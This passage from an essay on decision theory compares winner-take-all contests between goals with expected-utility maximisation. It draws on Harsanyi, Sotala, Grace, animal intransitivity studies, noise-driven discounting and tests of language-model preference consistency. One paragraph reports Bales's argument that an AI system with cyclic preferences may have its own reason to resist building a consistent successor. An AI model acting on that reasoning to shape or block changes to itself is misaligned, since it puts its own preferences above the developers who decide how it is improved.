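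Both goals could still do better under an agreement, such as taking c whenever state Y comes up and on some visits to state X. The goals share the same beliefs about how often each state comes up. By the economist John Harsanyi's theorem, any agreement that can't be improved for one goal without hurting the other therefore makes the agent act as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the two goals' utilities, with fixed weights. Here the weights are always four to one in favour of goal 1, which already wins nine times in ten and would do worse under an agreement that treated the two equally. Bargaining can thus lead the agent to maximise a utility function, but one that keeps some of the contest's bias towards goal 1.

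### Weighted bids and blocked improvements

The agent might not need a contract if its contest were already close to an expected-utility calculation. Kaj Sotala suggests this is true of people in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019), building on the basal ganglia model of competing bids. Each bid reflects one part of the mind's estimate of the probability that an action is best. The brain gives more weight to bids about important matters, such as survival, than to those about less important ones, such as creative exploration. Multiplying probability by importance is roughly an expected-utility calculation, and Sotala thinks evolution and culture have set the weights so that the results are good for genetic fitness on average.

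The suggestion works only if bids for the same action add up. In Sotala's account they seem to, since picturing the benefits of exercise can activate more parts of the mind that bid for it. Suppose a habit of looking at one's phone bids 5, while concerns about health and strength bid 4 and 3 for exercise. Exercise wins by 7 to 5 if the bids add up, but the phone wins by 5 to 4 if only the strongest bid counts, however well evolution has set the weights. Sotala's view is therefore a better defence of the adding rule than of winner-take-all choice.

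Sotala also describes how people correct themselves. If somebody points out a quicker order for the daily chores, most people adopt it. They fail to change when a heavily weighted part of the mind expects the new behaviour to be dangerous, or when they have no opportunity to evaluate it. They also tend to keep a habit that has repeatedly rewarded them if the case for changing rests on less direct evidence, such as a study of long-term health risks.

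A winner-take-all agent that improved by acquiring strong new goals could get better at avoiding particular disasters without getting closer to maximising anything. Imagine a man, Eric, whose mind develops in this way. He learned as a child that it was unsafe to disagree with people. As an adult he agrees to too much, but the part of his mind that fears refusing is too strong for him to overrule. Another part starts keeping him away from people who might ask for things. When that isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse. Each new part reduces the harm done by the previous one, but none of them weighs Eric's fear against the problems it causes him.

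Sotala argues that a person who keeps a bad habit may not be inconsistent, because the mind as a whole hasn't concluded that changing would be better. But if the mind's conclusion is just whatever the contest produces, almost any behaviour would count as consistent by this argument. Sotala does allow for real failures, especially in people under great stress, whose protective reactions can set each other off until they can no longer plan.

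### Would an inconsistent agent want to change?

Katja Grace, who writes about the future of AI, has questioned whether an agent with inconsistent preferences has any reason to reform them. Someone who pays a penny to go around a preference cycle has lost a penny for nothing, but by their own preferences every step was an improvement. It is unclear why they should reform because of the penny and ignore the improvements.

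In Grace's example, a person is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. By trading repeatedly, this person can reach almost any combination of apples and dollars without making a trade that seems bad, so they are in effect indifferent between having a lot and having very little. Becoming more consistent and becoming less consistent then both count as improvements. Grace observes that people do seem to become more consistent over time and asks why the change goes in that direction.

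In the three-place example, a full round of swaps sets back the winner-take-all agent's food, water and safety goals by 0.3 each, with no gain in return. Preventing the full round would therefore serve all three goals, even if the selector that combines them has no preferences of its own.

There is much less reason to expect the competing goals to favour the same replacement for the contest. Suppose the animal could permanently adopt a utility function that ranks A, B or C highest, and would then always go to that place. Choosing between two of these functions amounts to choosing between two places, so the function for A beats the one for B, the one for B beats the one for C, and the one for C beats the one for A. The animal can't use its present rule to choose a consistent replacement without running into the cycle again.

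Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, argues that an AI system with inconsistent preferences can have a reason of its own not to design a consistent successor. If the system's preferences form a cycle, a consistent successor must lack at least one of them. Suppose the system prefers C to A but its successor prefers A to C. The successor would then pay to swap C for A, which the original system considers worse.

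### When inconsistent choices maximise fitness

Natural selection can shape an agent's choices without its consent, but it doesn't always favour transitive ones. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) show in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* that a strategy that maximises an animal's fitness can produce intransitive choices. The options present now affect what the animal can expect later. Even an option it doesn't choose can insure it against a run of bad luck, and this can change which of the other options is best.

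The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* explains a later result by McNamara, Trimmer and Houston about the time that each option takes. If an animal prefers an orange to a banana and a banana to an apple, we still can't tell whether it should choose an orange or an apple, because each fruit takes a different time to eat.

An invented example shows how this can produce a full cycle. Berries give an animal 3 units of energy in one hour, leaves give 4 in two hours, and a nut gives 5 in five hours. Leaves are always available where they grow, while berries and nuts are rare.

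- *Berries or leaves.* An hour spent on berries brings 3 units, and an hour on leaves brings 2, so the animal takes berries when it finds them.
- *Leaves or a nut.* In the five hours that a nut takes, the animal could get 10 units from leaves, so it ignores the nut.
- *A nut or berries.* Where no leaves grow, suppose the animal searches for ten hours on average before it finds berries and a nut together, and has time for only one of them before both are gone. The nut brings 5 units every 15 hours and the berries bring 3 every 11, or 0.33 an hour compared with 0.27. The animal takes the nut.

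The animal prefers berries to leaves, leaves to a nut and a nut to berries, yet it gets as much energy as possible in each place. An agent that maximised total energy would make the same choices, so this kind of intransitivity doesn't support winner-take-all choice. Nor is it a reason to expect selection to preserve the cycle among the three places, which maximising energy doesn't explain.

Real animals sometimes choose as if they were maximising utility and sometimes don't. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019), nematode worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. Different rankings in different worms didn't explain this cycle, and the paper's full title places the cause within single sensory neurons, before any contest between needs. The researchers had to search for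 a combination of doses that produced the cycle reliably. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (2023), worms of the same species chose as if they were maximising a utility function when both the quality and the amount of food varied. The paper also lists transitive choices in primates, birds, fish, bees, fruit flies and slime moulds. A plausible explanation is that selection removes inconsistencies in common and important choices and leaves some in rare ones, though neither experiment tested this.

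### Discarding information to resist noise

Intransitive choice might also be a side effect of a good way to handle noise. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, tested this with 93 people in four experiments. In the first, 28 people watched two rows of nine bars, one pair at a time for 0.4 seconds each, and chose the row with the greater average height. On some trials the averages were equal, but one row had the taller bar in six of the nine pairs. The researchers designed three such rows so that A had the taller bar in most pairs against B, B against C, and C against A.

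People chose the row that won more pairs 61% to 63% of the time in all three comparisons, although both rows had the same average height. In the fourth experiment, 21 people chose between job candidates, with bars showing each candidate's intelligence, motivation and experience. The researchers repeated the same three comparisons many times with each person, and 11 of the 21 had significantly intransitive preferences. A stricter test, which Tsetsos and colleagues consider too conservative for this task, found intransitive preferences in only three people.

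Their explanation is that people add up the bars but give less weight to the shorter bar in each pair. Suppose one option scores 6, 6 and 5 on three attributes, and another scores 5, 5 and 6. The totals are 17 and 16. If the lower score in each pair counts for half, the totals become 14.5 and 11, so the lead grows from 1 to 3.5. Random noise that enters after this step is less likely to reverse the choice. The method can also pick the option with the lower total. Scores of 9, 5 and 5 add up to 19, and scores of 6, 6 and 6 add up to 18, but after the discount the totals are 14 and 15.

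In simulations, discounting the lower scores reduced accuracy when noise affected only the individual scores. When noise also affected the adding ("late noise"), some discounting gave the highest accuracy, and the best amount of discounting increased with the late noise. People whose choices showed more late noise discounted more in all four experiments, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.81. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* (2022) found a similar relationship, with a correlation above 0.43. These correlations are consistent with people adapting to their own noise, but they don't show that the noise causes the discounting.

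This defends throwing away information, but only weakly defends letting the strongest goal decide. The method picks a winner on each attribute, then counts all the attributes towards the total. If the animal with three places used this method and halved the lower value on each attribute, B would beat A by 3 to 2.5, C would beat B and A would beat C, each by the same margin. That cycle runs in the same direction as the one from majority voting and in the opposite direction to the one that loss reports produce.

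An engineer may also not need the method. Tsetsos and colleagues note that amplifying all inputs equally could overcome late noise as well, but they assume that a brain lacks the resources to do this. A computer adding up stored numbers has almost no late noise to overcome.

### What selection can change

Selection can only improve the parts of an agent that vary. In Humphrys's house robot, the genetic algorithm adjusted the sizes of the rewards but did not change the contest. No such adjustment would help the agent with states X and Y. Making goal 1 stronger lets it win more often, but the agent still takes a or b, because c is not the highest-valued action for either goal in either state.

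Suppose the agent acquires a third goal, under which each action's value is the sum of its values under the other two. Action c has a value of 1.6 under this goal, while the reports from goals 1 and 2 never exceed 1, so with level reports the new goal wins in both states and the agent takes c. The agent still follows its strongest goal, but it now acts exactly as it would under the adding rule. Selection that rewarded a high total would favour such a goal and could make it stronger over time.

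This may be the easiest way for a winner-take-all agent to become a maximiser, but the agent has to learn the new goal's values. In the house robot's world, a single learner trained on the overall score did worst of all the methods because it had too many situations to learn about. Selection might then favour several narrow goals despite the waste.

### Advanced AI and language models

Much of this debate comes from attempts to predict how very capable AI systems will behave. A common argument is that agents that don't maximise expected utility can be exploited, that developers and competition will remove such weaknesses, and that advanced AI will therefore act as a maximiser. Bales rejects the argument in this form. He agrees that much work will go into making AI systems competent, but doubts that the benefits of full immunity to exploitation outweigh the drawbacks.

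Inconsistent preferences do an AI system no harm unless somebody knows about them, wants to exploit them and controls the right options. Such a person can also lie to the system or threaten it, and consistent preferences don't protect against either. The effort of making preferences consistent could instead go into something more useful, such as understanding financial markets better. Consistency across every possible situation may also require more computation than any system can perform.

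Bales supports this with the example of company boards, which face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, even though majority votes can produce cycles. The example suggests that organisations can succeed despite the risk of a cycle, but boards seldom face a trader who can offer them every option in turn. Bales also mentions evidence that many animals satisfy the conditions of expected utility theory more closely than humans do, so greater intelligence may not bring greater consistency.

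He does accept a weaker conclusion, that the risk of exploitation will push AI systems towards approximating a maximiser, mostly in situations that they often meet or where somebody is likely to exploit them. This seems about right for winner-take-all agents too. Training would probably remove a preference cycle that left an agent worse off every day, but might never remove one among options that the agent hardly ever saw together.

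*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measured how consistent language models' preferences are by asking models to choose between pairs of described outcomes and fitting a utility function to each model's choices. Larger models' choices fitted a single function better and contained fewer cycles, and their choices between gambles came closer to maximising expected utility. This counts against the idea that greater capability makes preferences less consistent, at least for the models available in early 2025. But the models had to pick one of the two outcomes, so the format hid any gaps in their preferences. Answers to hypothetical questions may also differ from what a model does when it acts as an agent.

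Such tests don't reveal how an agent makes its choices. An agent with two goals and loss reports would pass any test that offered two options at a time, including gambles, because it always picks the option with the higher total. An agent with level reports would pass as long as every outcome was certain, but fail when offered a coin toss between two things it ranked equally. An agent that added up its goals' values with some random error would occasionally choose in cycles, even with no winner-take-all contest between its goals. To detect such a contest from choices alone, a tester would have to know enough about the goals to construct options on which one goal has a large stake and several others have smaller stakes on the opposite side.
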